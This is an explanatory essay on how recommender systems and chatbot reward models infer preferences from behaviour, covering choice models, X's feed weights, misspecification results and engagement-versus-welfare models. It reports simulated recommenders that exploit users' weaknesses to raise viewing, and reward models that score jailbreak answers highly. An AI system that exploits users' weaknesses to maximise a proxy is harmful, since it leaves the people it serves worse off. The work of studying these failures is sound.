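# Systems that learn what users want from what they do, and how they go wrong

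## How a system learns preferences from behaviour

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system estimates what a person wants, largely from what the person does, and then acts on the estimate. A video service estimates taste from what people watch. A learning thermostat uses manual temperature changes, and companies that make chatbots and coding assistants use which answers users keep or discard, and how they rate them. Users rarely write down what they want, and most could not do so in full if asked. Designers therefore rely on behaviour, which they can collect in enormous quantity at almost no cost.

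People act for many reasons, and wanting the thing in front of them is only one. How much of a problem this is depends on how the system uses the record of their actions.

### One evening on a video service

A subscriber opens a video service, sees a baking contest and a documentary about a civil war on the home screen, and starts the baking contest. The service records her choice, the alternatives on the screen and how many minutes she watches. This is *implicit feedback*, behaviour that a system treats as evidence of preference although the user did not offer it as a judgement. If she presses a thumbs-up button at the end, she gives *explicit feedback*, a signal she sends to tell the service something.

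To get from a record of choices to an estimate of what she likes, the service needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how a person's preferences produce her behaviour. The standard one gives every option a score and lets the chance of a choice depend on the gap between scores:

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(a) − r(b))))

Here a and b are the two programmes, and r(a) and r(b) are their scores, the model's estimates of how much she wants each one. The function exp raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. β, which is zero or more, sets how closely her choices follow the scores. She picks at random if β is zero and takes the higher-scoring programme almost every time if β is very large. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model equivalent to the β = 1 version in 1952, and Lambert presents it in *Lecture 8* of a course on training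 language models as the step that turns human comparisons into scores.

Suppose she is offered the same two programmes on a hundred evenings and picks the baking contest on 73 of them. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. Under the model, those odds equal exp(β(r(a) − r(b))), so with β = 1 the score difference is the natural logarithm of 2.7, which is about 1. The choices determine only the difference, so scores of 1 and 0 fit them exactly as well as scores of 6 and 5. If the designers had assumed β = 2, the same choices would have implied a difference of about 0.5.

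The service then scores the rest of the catalogue, including titles she has never seen, by how closely they resemble titles that she or similar viewers chose. It puts the highest-scoring ones at the top of the screen, records how she reacts, and uses the updated record to make its next estimates.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that learns from what a user watches. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos and earns a point if the user watches it to the end. Every video has five features that affect enjoyment, such as genre and storyline, and five that work as tricks, such as cliffhangers. Every user has five corresponding tastes and five corresponding weaknesses. The chance of a full viewing is exp(−T² − W²), where T is the distance between the video's enjoyment features and the user's tastes, and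 W is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. A recommender that starts with no information about the user generates 1,000 hypothetical users and gives more weight to those whose viewing would have matched the record so far. It then picks the video with the highest average chance of a full viewing across the weighted users.

That recommender begins with a success rate below 40 per cent and improves. One that has complete information about the user from the start gets about 77 per cent, and the others converge on its behaviour as they learn. Gorman and Armstrong also tested a recommender that always picks the video closest to the user's tastes. The user watches only about 46 per cent of its picks but is better off, with a reward of roughly +3 a day, against −2.4 under the recommender with the 77 per cent rate. Zero on this scale is the value of whatever else the user would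 have done with the time. The signs depend on a break-even point that Gorman and Armstrong chose, and on their assumption that tricks are worth nothing to the viewer, so the simulation doesn't show whether real services leave people worse off. A more telling result came from a recommender that started with information only about the user's tastes. As it learned the user's weaknesses too, it got more videos watched, and the user's reward fell.

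### What a choice is evidence of

Gorman and Armstrong could compare viewing with enjoyment because they had written the tastes into the program. Outside a simulation, somebody has to decide what counts as evidence of a taste. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson made an influential proposal to describe consumers by what they buy, without referring to their inner satisfactions. A shopper who buys apples when she could have afforded pears has shown that she prefers apples. Economists call a preference inferred from what a person chooses or does a *revealed preference*. The subscriber's 73 evenings of baking are an example. A *stated preference* is one she reports when asked, such as telling a survey that she would like more documentaries. Her *considered preference* is what she would choose with good information, real options and enough self-control. On weeknights that might be an earlier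 bedtime, which the home screen doesn't offer, and at the weekend it might be the documentary.

What people choose can differ from what they prefer, partly because people are inconsistent and give in to things in the evening that they regret in the morning. Lambert recounts that Amartya Sen objected in 1973 that choice and preference are different things. Gorman and Armstrong distrust both stated preferences and choices as easy measures of what people want, because people often do not state what they really want, and trivial changes in how options are presented can alter what they choose.

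Logs don't record users' considered preferences, so a company optimises a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what users want, for example minutes watched. Many common proxies are forms of *engagement*, which means measured use of a service, such as clicks, replies or time spent.

Netflix built its early recommendations on star ratings, and according to MacRumors (2017) its members had at one point awarded over 10 billion of them. But members would give a documentary five stars and a silly film three, and then watch silly films more often. Todd Yellin, the company's vice-president of product, told journalists that Netflix had demoted ratings because "the implicit signal of your behavior is more important". In April 2017 it replaced the stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down.

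The thumbs were still explicit feedback. Liedtke (2017), in *Netflix is looking for a thumbs-up as star ratings fade away*, says Netflix made the change because it was dissatisfied with how much feedback it was getting; in tests, thumbs drew 200 per cent more ratings than stars. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* adds that many members were confused about what the stars did, because on shopping and review sites a star rating feeds a public average, while Netflix used it to adjust one person's suggestions. The "% Match" figure that replaced the stars beside each title came from viewing habits and behaviour alone. Gorman and Armstrong describe a longer shift from ratings to engagement and eventually to retention, meaning whether subscribers stay.

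Yellin's comparison shows less than it seems to, because ratings and plays may measure different things. Five stars may reflect whether a subscriber thinks a film is good, while a play on a Tuesday night may reflect what she can face after work. A company that wants to predict what she will watch on Tuesday nights should use the plays. But neither kind of data shows whether she would endorse a home screen based on those choices.

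### How a feed adds up predicted actions

A social media feed has more to go on than plays and thumbs, and so it needs a way to combine many kinds of behaviour into one ranking. The description that X (2026) published with the code of its For You feed sets out the usual method. A neural network reads the user's history of likes, replies and other reactions. For each candidate post it predicts the probability that this user will take each of a list of actions, from liking it to reporting it. The feed then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

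score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

X released its working weights in August 2026, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists many of them. The table applies four of these weights to two imaginary posts, a pleasant photograph and a provocative opinion. The probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Photograph: probability | Contribution | Opinion: probability | Contribution |
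|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.150 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.002 | 0.0001 | −0.023 |
| **Score** | | | **0.093** | | **0.167** |

Replies make the opinion rank higher, even though this user is less than half as likely to like it and ten times as likely to report it.

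The formula multiplies the weights by predictions about one viewer and does not count the reactions a post has already received. X's developers added a note to the code to correct people who had divided 234 by 0.5 and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so without a very large weight it would barely affect the sum. The system then adjusts the sum in ways that have little to do with predicted reactions. For example, posts from accounts the viewer does not follow lose a quarter of their score, and repeated posts by one author lose progressively more.

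The weights are in effect X's choice model, because they reflect an assumption about how much each action reveals. The network learns the probabilities from data, but the weights are constants in a configuration file that the company can change at any time. When X, then called Twitter, published its formula in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. In the 2026 list, it counts as much as five. The comparison is loose because weights also compensate for how rare an action is, but it seems unlikely that users came to value replies so much less.

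The signals used have changed too. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who analysed the 2023 release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, was pleased to find no sign that the formula rewarded pausing over a post, because people pause over trashy content that they would never choose to share. By August 2026 the formula included viewing time. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's account of the released code, puts the weight at 0.004 per predicted second, so 125 predicted seconds contribute as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October Elon Musk announced new models to predict how long users view a post and whether they read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out that X has not disclosed how much influence these models will have relative to the existing signals.

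### From observed behaviour to comparisons on request

Computer scientists came to Samuelson's problem through reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that awards points, and the system searches for the behaviour that earns the most. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for the reverse task, *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would have been sensible.

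Lambert finds it odd that developers of language models hardly use this method, since it is close in spirit to what they do. They mostly show annotators two answers to the same request and ask them to pick the better one. Lambert's example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different models. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, but a reader who could not write a better one can still say which she prefers. Developers collect many such picks and fit the Bradley–Terry formula to them. This produces a *reward model*, a learned function that gives higher scores to outputs it predicts people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

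Annotators give their judgements deliberately, so interpreting them takes less guesswork than interpreting clicks, but it still takes plenty. Lambert describes the reward model as compressing helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste into a single number, along with the annotator's culture and the interface that recorded the choice. Early annotators for Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so someone who found two answers equally good still had to favour one. The public comparison site Chatbot Arena let people declare a tie, so the same person could produce different data there.

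### Where error enters

Some recorded behaviour does not reflect what the user wants. A series may keep playing after the subscriber falls asleep, or a guest may turn up the thermostat. Gorman and Armstrong cite an experiment on hyperlinks that found "negative engagement", the researchers' term for people clicking more because they could not find the information they had come for. A system that maximised clicks there would have made the pages worse. Designers can filter out some misleading signals. According to Antipov, X uses a negative reaction for ranking only if the person was shown the post in their home feed, so a group that follows a link to mass-report a post should have little effect on its ranking.

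The choice model can go wrong even when the record is accurate. The baking contest was picked 73 times, but the formula attributes every choice to the subscriber's own taste, even if a child in the household made twenty of them. A single score also assumes that people's preferences are consistent, for instance that someone who prefers a to b and b to c will prefer a to c. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern listed the conditions in 1947, and Lambert concludes that essentially none of them hold for the preferences that go into language models.

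Optimisation adds further error. Scores that are right on average are still too high for some videos and too low for others, and a system that picks the top-scoring video out of 1,000 will tend to pick one whose score is too high. This matters more the harder the system searches, and can lead to *overoptimisation*, where raising the proxy further either stops helping the user or harms them.

Finally, the system's decisions affect the data it learns from next. Suppose the service now shows the baking contest first in the row, and that this position alone raises the subscriber's picks from 73 in a hundred to 82. The formula returns a score difference of about 1.5 instead of 1, though her taste has not changed. This feedback also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how a live system behaves. Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned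 against inferring that those posts reached two to four times as many people, because the effect on reach depends on how users and the algorithm respond to each other, and only the company could measure it. If months of baking contests did change what the subscriber likes, her viewing record might look much the same as if only the position had influenced her picks.

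## Why the same behaviour fits many different preferences

The subscriber's viewing record would be ambiguous even if the home screen had no influence on it. What she does depends on what she wants and on how she pursues it, including how far ahead she thinks, what she believes about the programmes and which mistakes she tends to make. The service records only the combined result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that no amount of observation can separate the two parts without additional assumptions.

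### Three explanations for the same evenings

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person by two objects. One is a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The other is a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and therefore contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. Together they produce a *policy* π, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation:

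p(R) = π

The observer has to infer p and R from π. To give the observer the best chance, Armstrong and Mindermann assume it already knows π perfectly, so watching for longer would add nothing.

Suppose the subscriber always picks the baking contest on weeknights and the documentary at weekends. At least three combinations of reward and planner produce exactly this policy. The table gives the weeknight values; at weekends the two programmes swap values.

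| Explanation | Reward for baking | Reward for documentary | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit and ignores rewards |

Three explanations fit a viewer's choices: she likes what she watches, she dislikes it and always picks what she likes least, or she doesn't care what she watches. All three predict the same choice on every future evening, but they call for different recommendations. Even the first, which assumes she chooses rationally, is a poor explanation because it implies that she wants everything she does, including leaving a series on after she has fallen asleep.

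The third planner also gives the general proof. Because it ignores its input and always outputs π, it is compatible with any reward function, so behaviour alone excludes none of them. The possible harm is large too. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever a system does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible course of action could lose.

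Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Not knowing whether a constant has been added to every score is harmless. Observing a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments resolves most other ambiguities, but more environments may not help if the agent is irrational.

The choice model from the video service has the same problem. Its formula depends on β(r(a) − r(b)), so reversing the sign of β and of every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Designers exclude the anti-rational viewer only by requiring β to be zero or more, a rule they could not have inferred from viewing records.

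Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the four tens. Her call fits both goals, even though one requires her to win the hand and the other requires her to lose it. An observer could look for other evidence, such as what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but would need assumptions about her to interpret that too.

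### Simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

Most people would reject the anti-rational explanation as far-fetched. The usual formal way to justify this is Occam's razor, the rule of choosing the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a reward and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them, known as Kolmogorov complexity.

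Any program that specifies p and R can produce π in one more step, by applying p to R. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. All three explanations in the table come close to that minimum, because each adds only a few short instructions to the policy, such as "award 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else".

A realistic model of how people turn preferences into actions has to include their biases. In one experiment on anchoring, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. The model has to include the size of that effect and of hundreds of others, so Occam's razor would favour simpler, unrealistic explanations.

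That last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people from different cultures, and even one person on different occasions, disagree about what is rational, so a realistic account must include many choices that π does not determine. The conjecture would fail in some programming languages, because program length depends on the language and somebody could design one in which the true explanation is a single character. But their argument about reversed preferences doesn't rely on the conjecture. A programmer can take any realistic pair, reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner reverse it back. The new program is barely longer than the old one and predicts identical behaviour, but it assigns the person the opposite preferences.

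People nevertheless routinely work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* that they cannot have derived from observation alone. These are beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong give the example, so obvious that nobody would think to write it down, that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is bad. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions of this kind, with enough data, will be enough to infer the rest.

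This reply is convincing for many everyday signals. A designer who assumes that people seldom press thumbs-down on something they like will rarely be wrong. The reply is weaker where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, such as whether watching a fourth episode at midnight was a treat or a lapse. Gorman and Armstrong also think that writing a full list of assumptions by hand would be prohibitively complex, so designers will work from an incomplete list, and some of its entries will be wrong.

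### How accurate a choice model has to be

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors the three most common choice models can tolerate. The simplest model assumes that people always take a best action. Boltzmann rationality extends the formula from the video service to sequences of actions. The maximum causal entropy model assumes that people pursue reward plus a bonus for random behaviour.

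A hypothetical system with unlimited data can be judged by two standards. The weaker standard requires the learned reward function to have the same best policies as the true reward function. The stricter standard requires the learned function to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones.

| Assumed choice model | Errors tolerated under the weaker standard | Errors tolerated under the stricter standard |
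|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | Fails even without errors |
| Boltzmann | Any behaviour in which every action is possible and the best ones are the most probable | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The Boltzmann model is the most robust of the three, but none of them is robust to mistakes about how much a person discounts the future or about the likely results of her actions. Skalse and Abate show that the same is true of most natural choice models.

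A system that assumes the wrong discount rate can misjudge what a person wants. Suppose a person takes an option worth 10 points today over one worth 15 points tomorrow, because she values tomorrow's points at half of today's. If the system assumes she values them at nine-tenths, it will conclude that tomorrow's option is worth at most 11.1 points to her, since otherwise she would have waited. If it later has to choose for her between that option and one worth 12 points on the same day, it will choose the 12-point option, even though the other is worth 15 points to her.

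Under these standards, a reward function that is almost right counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct results, but they do not prove it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures how far off the inferred reward is, and reports one alarming and one encouraging result.

A model of how a person makes choices can be as close as one likes to their true behaviour, in every situation, and still lead a system to infer a reward that is very wrong. Hong and colleagues prove this for tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. They imagine a person with a strange bias towards exactly the actions that the system happened to observe. They consider this unlikely in practice, and it is hard to think of a real bias that would fit a dataset so closely.

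The encouraging result needs a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause her to switch to vanilla. Under this condition the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the average error in the choice model:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed behaviour

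Here c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the divergence is zero if the assumed model matches the person exactly. A designer who reduces the divergence therefore lowers the limit on the error.

Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated people who moved around a grid where 30 per cent of moves went astray. Some underestimated how often that happened, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, small errors in the choice model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. A system that assumed near-perfect piloting wrongly inferred where they were trying to land, and its estimate improved steadily as its choice model came closer to how they actually played.

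This is good evidence that improving a choice model usually helps. It is weaker evidence of how accurate the estimates will be for something as complicated as taste in television, because each test involved inferring only one unknown number. The guarantees can also be very loose. For a task with four actions, rewards no larger than 1 and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.99, the formula for short-sightedness allows a divergence of up to 400, which rules out almost nothing. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data single out one true reward function, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

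Ignoring a person's bias can distort what a system learns more than the bias itself does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various irrationalities and compared a system that knew the type of irrationality with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption harmed the system's inferences far more than the differences between irrationalities did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a larger one further away, and the system concludes that the larger one hardly appeals to her.

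The system can also be wrong about which options a person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who can't effectively judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that models her as having compared both will infer that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. They also find that some mistakes about the options do much less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure can err in the safer direction. A video service has a record of what was on the screen, but not of which titles the subscriber noticed or what else she could have done that evening.

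### One score for many people

Chatbot companies usually fit one reward model to the pooled judgements of many people, which adds another ambiguity. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's data. It might be who made the comparison, their instructions or their mood. A learning thermostat in a shared flat has the same problem if it records that somebody turned the dial but not who.

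Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when preferences depend on hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a model flexible enough to give any option any score.

This can put an option first that most people would reject in favour of another. Suppose 60 per cent of users rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60 to 40 and C by the same margin, so its average win rate is 0.6. B gets only 40 per cent against A but beats C every time, because everyone prefers it to C. Its average is 0.7. C averages 0.2. The learned scores therefore put B first, although a majority prefers A. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each option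 as tying with itself, which changes the averages to 0.63 for B and 0.57 for A but not the order.)

Fitting the formula with β = 1 and setting A's score at 0 gives B a score of about 0.31 and C about −1.24. These scores reproduce the three average win rates and get every individual pair wrong:

| Comparison | Users who prefer the first answer | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
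| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A would have won if the company had never collected comparisons with C, an answer that nobody ranks first.

B may still be the better answer, since nobody ranks it last and 40 per cent of users rank A last. The rankings can't settle this, because they don't show how much people care. Suppose the majority values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0 points, and the minority values them at 0, 10 and 9. B then has an average value of 9.4, against 6 for A. But if the majority's values are 10, 1 and 0, and the minority's are 0, 2 and 1, A averages 6 and B only 1.4. Users would answer every comparison the same way in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average value of each option.

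Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. When the company trains the chatbot on user feedback, it mentions the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some low-income students lose information they need to afford college. An average that accounted for how much each group cared would keep the chatbot mentioning the grant. The researchers point out that the same method could be dangerous elsewhere, because it would also favour small groups with extreme preferences.

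The Borda count gives the same ranking as average value if hidden context acts like random noise that has the same spread for every option and is independent across options. Ordinary carelessness among annotators may come close to this, but differences in income or purpose do not, because they affect some answers far more than others.

Users who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the 60 per cent in the example falsely rank the answers A, C, B, the average win rates become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so A, the answer they wanted, wins.

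Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for this effect in real data, using a set of comparisons from Anthropic in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7 per cent of these prompts. The figure was 52.4 per cent for a model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both.

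One remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range indicates that people may have judged the answer by different standards. When ranking answers by the low end of the range, the best version ranked the harmful answer higher in 13.4 per cent of cases. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2 per cent, against 68.2 per cent for the standard model. The method detects the disagreement without anyone labelling which instruction each annotator followed, but somebody still has to decide what to do about it. Favouring the low end makes sense for dangerous requests but would not help the students who need to hear about the grant.

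### When users rate answers to their own questions

Hidden context becomes harder to handle when it also affects what people ask. Suppose clinicians write 90 per cent of the medical questions in a chatbot's feedback data and patients write the rest. Clinicians prefer the technical answer 90 per cent of the time, and patients 20 per cent of the time. The technical answer therefore wins 83 per cent of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to favour technical answers to medical questions. If the company then releases the chatbot to the public, where nine out of ten people with a medical question are patients, only 27 per cent of the new comparisons would favour the technical answer.

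Statisticians call this *confounding*. A third factor, here the user's profession, influences both the question and the preference, so the question itself appears to determine which answer is better. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, argue that the usual way of collecting feedback is prone to this problem because companies take whatever prompts users happen to write. They find that changing a reward model's architecture can help only up to a point, and recommend collecting comparisons in a planned way to control for such factors. In the medical example, a company could ask clinicians and patients to judge the same answers to the same questions.

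But the company has to know which factor to control for. In their experiments, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar had explicit access to each user's objectives, which real feedback data rarely contain. They suggest asking users to explain their choices, or inferring their objectives from demographic information or earlier conversations. Inferring objectives from earlier conversations brings back the original problem, because the company again needs a theory of how people's objectives affect what they do.

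The usual accuracy test, which checks whether the reward model predicts comparisons held back from training, would not reveal the mistake. In the medical example, the held-back comparisons would come from the same mixture of clinicians and patients as the training data, so a model that always favoured the technical answer would be right 83 per cent of the time. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports a similar failure in control tasks for which the researchers knew the true reward. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons and included all the information needed to infer that reward. The models predicted held-back comparisons about as well as the ones they had trained on. But policies optimised for the learned reward did very badly on the true one, and the learned reward functions still scored them above policies trained on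 the true reward.

### Knowing people's weaknesses without their values

Chan, Critch and Dragan's results suggest that a system should learn how people make mistakes so that it can correct for them. Gorman and Armstrong warn that a system can also use what it learns about people's weaknesses to exploit them. To get a person to do something, a system that has learned only what she values has to offer her something of value, while one that has learned only her weaknesses has to exploit them.

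In one simulated video service, a recommender started with full information about the user's weaknesses and none about her tastes, while another started with only her tastes. Both got the same number of videos watched, because the formula for whether she finished a video gave equal weight to tricks and enjoyment. The first recommender initially left her worse off because it chose the videos whose tricks worked best on her, but her losses shrank as it learned what she liked. A company that checked only how many videos people finished could not have told the two recommenders apart.

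Gorman and Armstrong conclude that systems should learn values directly, rather than learn biases first and then deduce values from behaviour. Their simulation supports this only for recommenders that use what they learn to get more videos watched. A recommender would have no reason to exploit a user's weaknesses if it used its knowledge of them only to estimate her tastes better, and then picked the video closest to those tastes. It is also unclear how a system could learn values directly, since Gorman and Armstrong distrust stated preferences too.

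The order in which a system learns things may matter even if its designers mean well. Gorman and Armstrong expect designers to work by trial and error, adding an assumption about people, checking what the system infers and revising the assumption. During this process, the system is already learning to predict what people will do, while its account of what they want is still incomplete.

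## When users do what they do not want to do

A guest at a party sits beside a bowl of potato chips and soon eats nearly all of them, so the host refills the bowl. She may be delighted, or she may have hoped he would move it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) start from this scene in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* because a company that runs a feed or a video service is in much the same position as the host. He wants his guest to have a good time but can see only what she eats, and if he mistakes eating for enjoyment, he will make her evening worse. If she had been eating salad, he could have safely assumed that she wanted more.

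Kleinberg and colleagues describe the guest's conflict by dividing her decision-making in two. *System 1* is impulsive and reaches for the next chip, however many she has eaten. *System 2* is deliberate and prefers a particular number of chips, which may be zero. They borrow the labels from psychology without relying on the theory behind them. They treat system 2's preferences as the guest's actual preferences, and everything the model implies about her welfare depends on that assumption.

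### A session, item by item

The model replaces the chips with a stream of posts or videos and describes a user's session with four numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more | 2 |
| W | Cost of the time an item takes, meaning what she could have gained by doing something else | 1 |
| q | Chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more | 0.8 |
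| p | Chance that an item appeals to system 1 and carries her straight to the next | Varies |

Kleinberg and colleagues call q the *span* of the content and p its *moreishness*, after "moreish", a British word for food that makes people want another bite.

When an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides. While system 2 still wants more, the appeal to system 1 makes no difference, because she would have stayed anyway. With q = 0.8, this part of the session lasts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 items on average. Each item adds 2 points and takes away 1, so she gains an average of 5 points.

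Then system 2 has had enough. Further items are worth nothing to it, but each still costs 1, and she can leave only after an item that fails to appeal to system 1. The chance that she sits through at least one unwanted item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on. These chances add up to an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted items. Putting the two parts of the session together gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

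expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user's system 2 also decides whether to open the app, and it anticipates what system 1 will do. If the expected utility is negative, she stays away and both quantities are zero.

| p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
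| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 0 (14 if she came) | 0 (−4 if she came) |

Kleinberg and colleagues give a formula for the value of p at which a visit stops being worthwhile:

p = 1 − W / ((v − W)/(1 − q) + W)

In the example this is 1 − 1/(5 + 1), or 5/6, which agrees with the table.

A company that makes its content steadily more moreish sees a user's sessions grow from 5 items to 10, and then she leaves, though her session lengths gave no sign that she would. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the content that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net utility of exactly zero. They connect this to people who publicly announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

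Even before she quits, session length doesn't show how much she benefits. Sessions of 9 items could come from content with p = 0.8 and q = 0.8, which gives her 1 point. They could also come from content with no moreishness and a span of 8/9, which holds her interest for longer and gives her 9 points.

The prediction that she quits abruptly depends on system 2 forecasting accurately. A user who underestimates how long system 1 will keep her there would keep visiting even though the visits leave her worse off. Taken literally, the model implies that barring people from an app they choose to open would never make them better off, yet some people in experiments have appeared happier after leaving social media. Kleinberg and colleagues do allow for content that reaches people without their opening the app, such as a clip embedded in a friend's message, which system 2 has no chance to refuse at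 the start.

The model also leaves out habit. Eating chips today does not make the guest want more tomorrow, so moreishness is narrower than addiction. Nor does the user try to influence what the platform will show her later. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses users who do this by engaging less than they would like. Kleinberg and colleagues show what session lengths can hide, but they do not estimate p or q for any real service, so their results do not show how often this happens.

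### When longer sessions are good for the user

A company can change p, q and v only indirectly, through features of its content such as topic, length or style. Each change affects all three numbers in ways the company does not observe. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations that the available content can produce the *content manifold*. Whether raising engagement helps the user depends on the shape of this set and the direction the company moves through it.

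Suppose the company starts with p = 0, q = 0.8 and v = 2, and finds better videos that raise q to 0.9 and v to 2.1. Sessions grow from 5 items to 10, and the user's net utility rises from 5 to 11, so the company is right to follow engagement in this case. The table above shows the opposite case, in which only p changes and every increase in engagement lowers the user's net utility.

Most real changes probably mix the two, since a video that grabs people may also be more enjoyable. Suppose an item's value is 2 + 0.8p, so that more moreish content is also better. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, where sessions last 6 items and net utility is 6, one point more than with no moreishness. Beyond that, the harm from unwanted items outweighs the benefit of the extra quality. But sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.9, where they last between 13 and 14 items and she gains nothing.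 A company that stops at 0.5 serves her better than one that avoids moreish content altogether, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend that the host ban chips.

They prove that when the most engaging content on a manifold is worse for the user than some other content there, it must be more moreish than that other content, or have a longer span and a lower value, or both. The second case can happen even to a user with perfect self-control. Someone learning to fix a tap might gain 5 points from five good videos. A padded series with v = 1.3 and q = 0.9 would keep her watching for ten videos, all of which system 2 chose to watch, but give her only 3 points.

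Engagement is a safe guide if no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues put a limit on what the user can lose under these conditions. If p is never above 0.1, every item's value is within 0.1 of 2, and her ideal session lasts 5 items, then she loses at most about 1.2 points out of roughly 5 when the system maximises engagement. These conditions look plausible for a collection of recipes, but much less so for a large feed that contains everything from celebrity gossip to science lessons.

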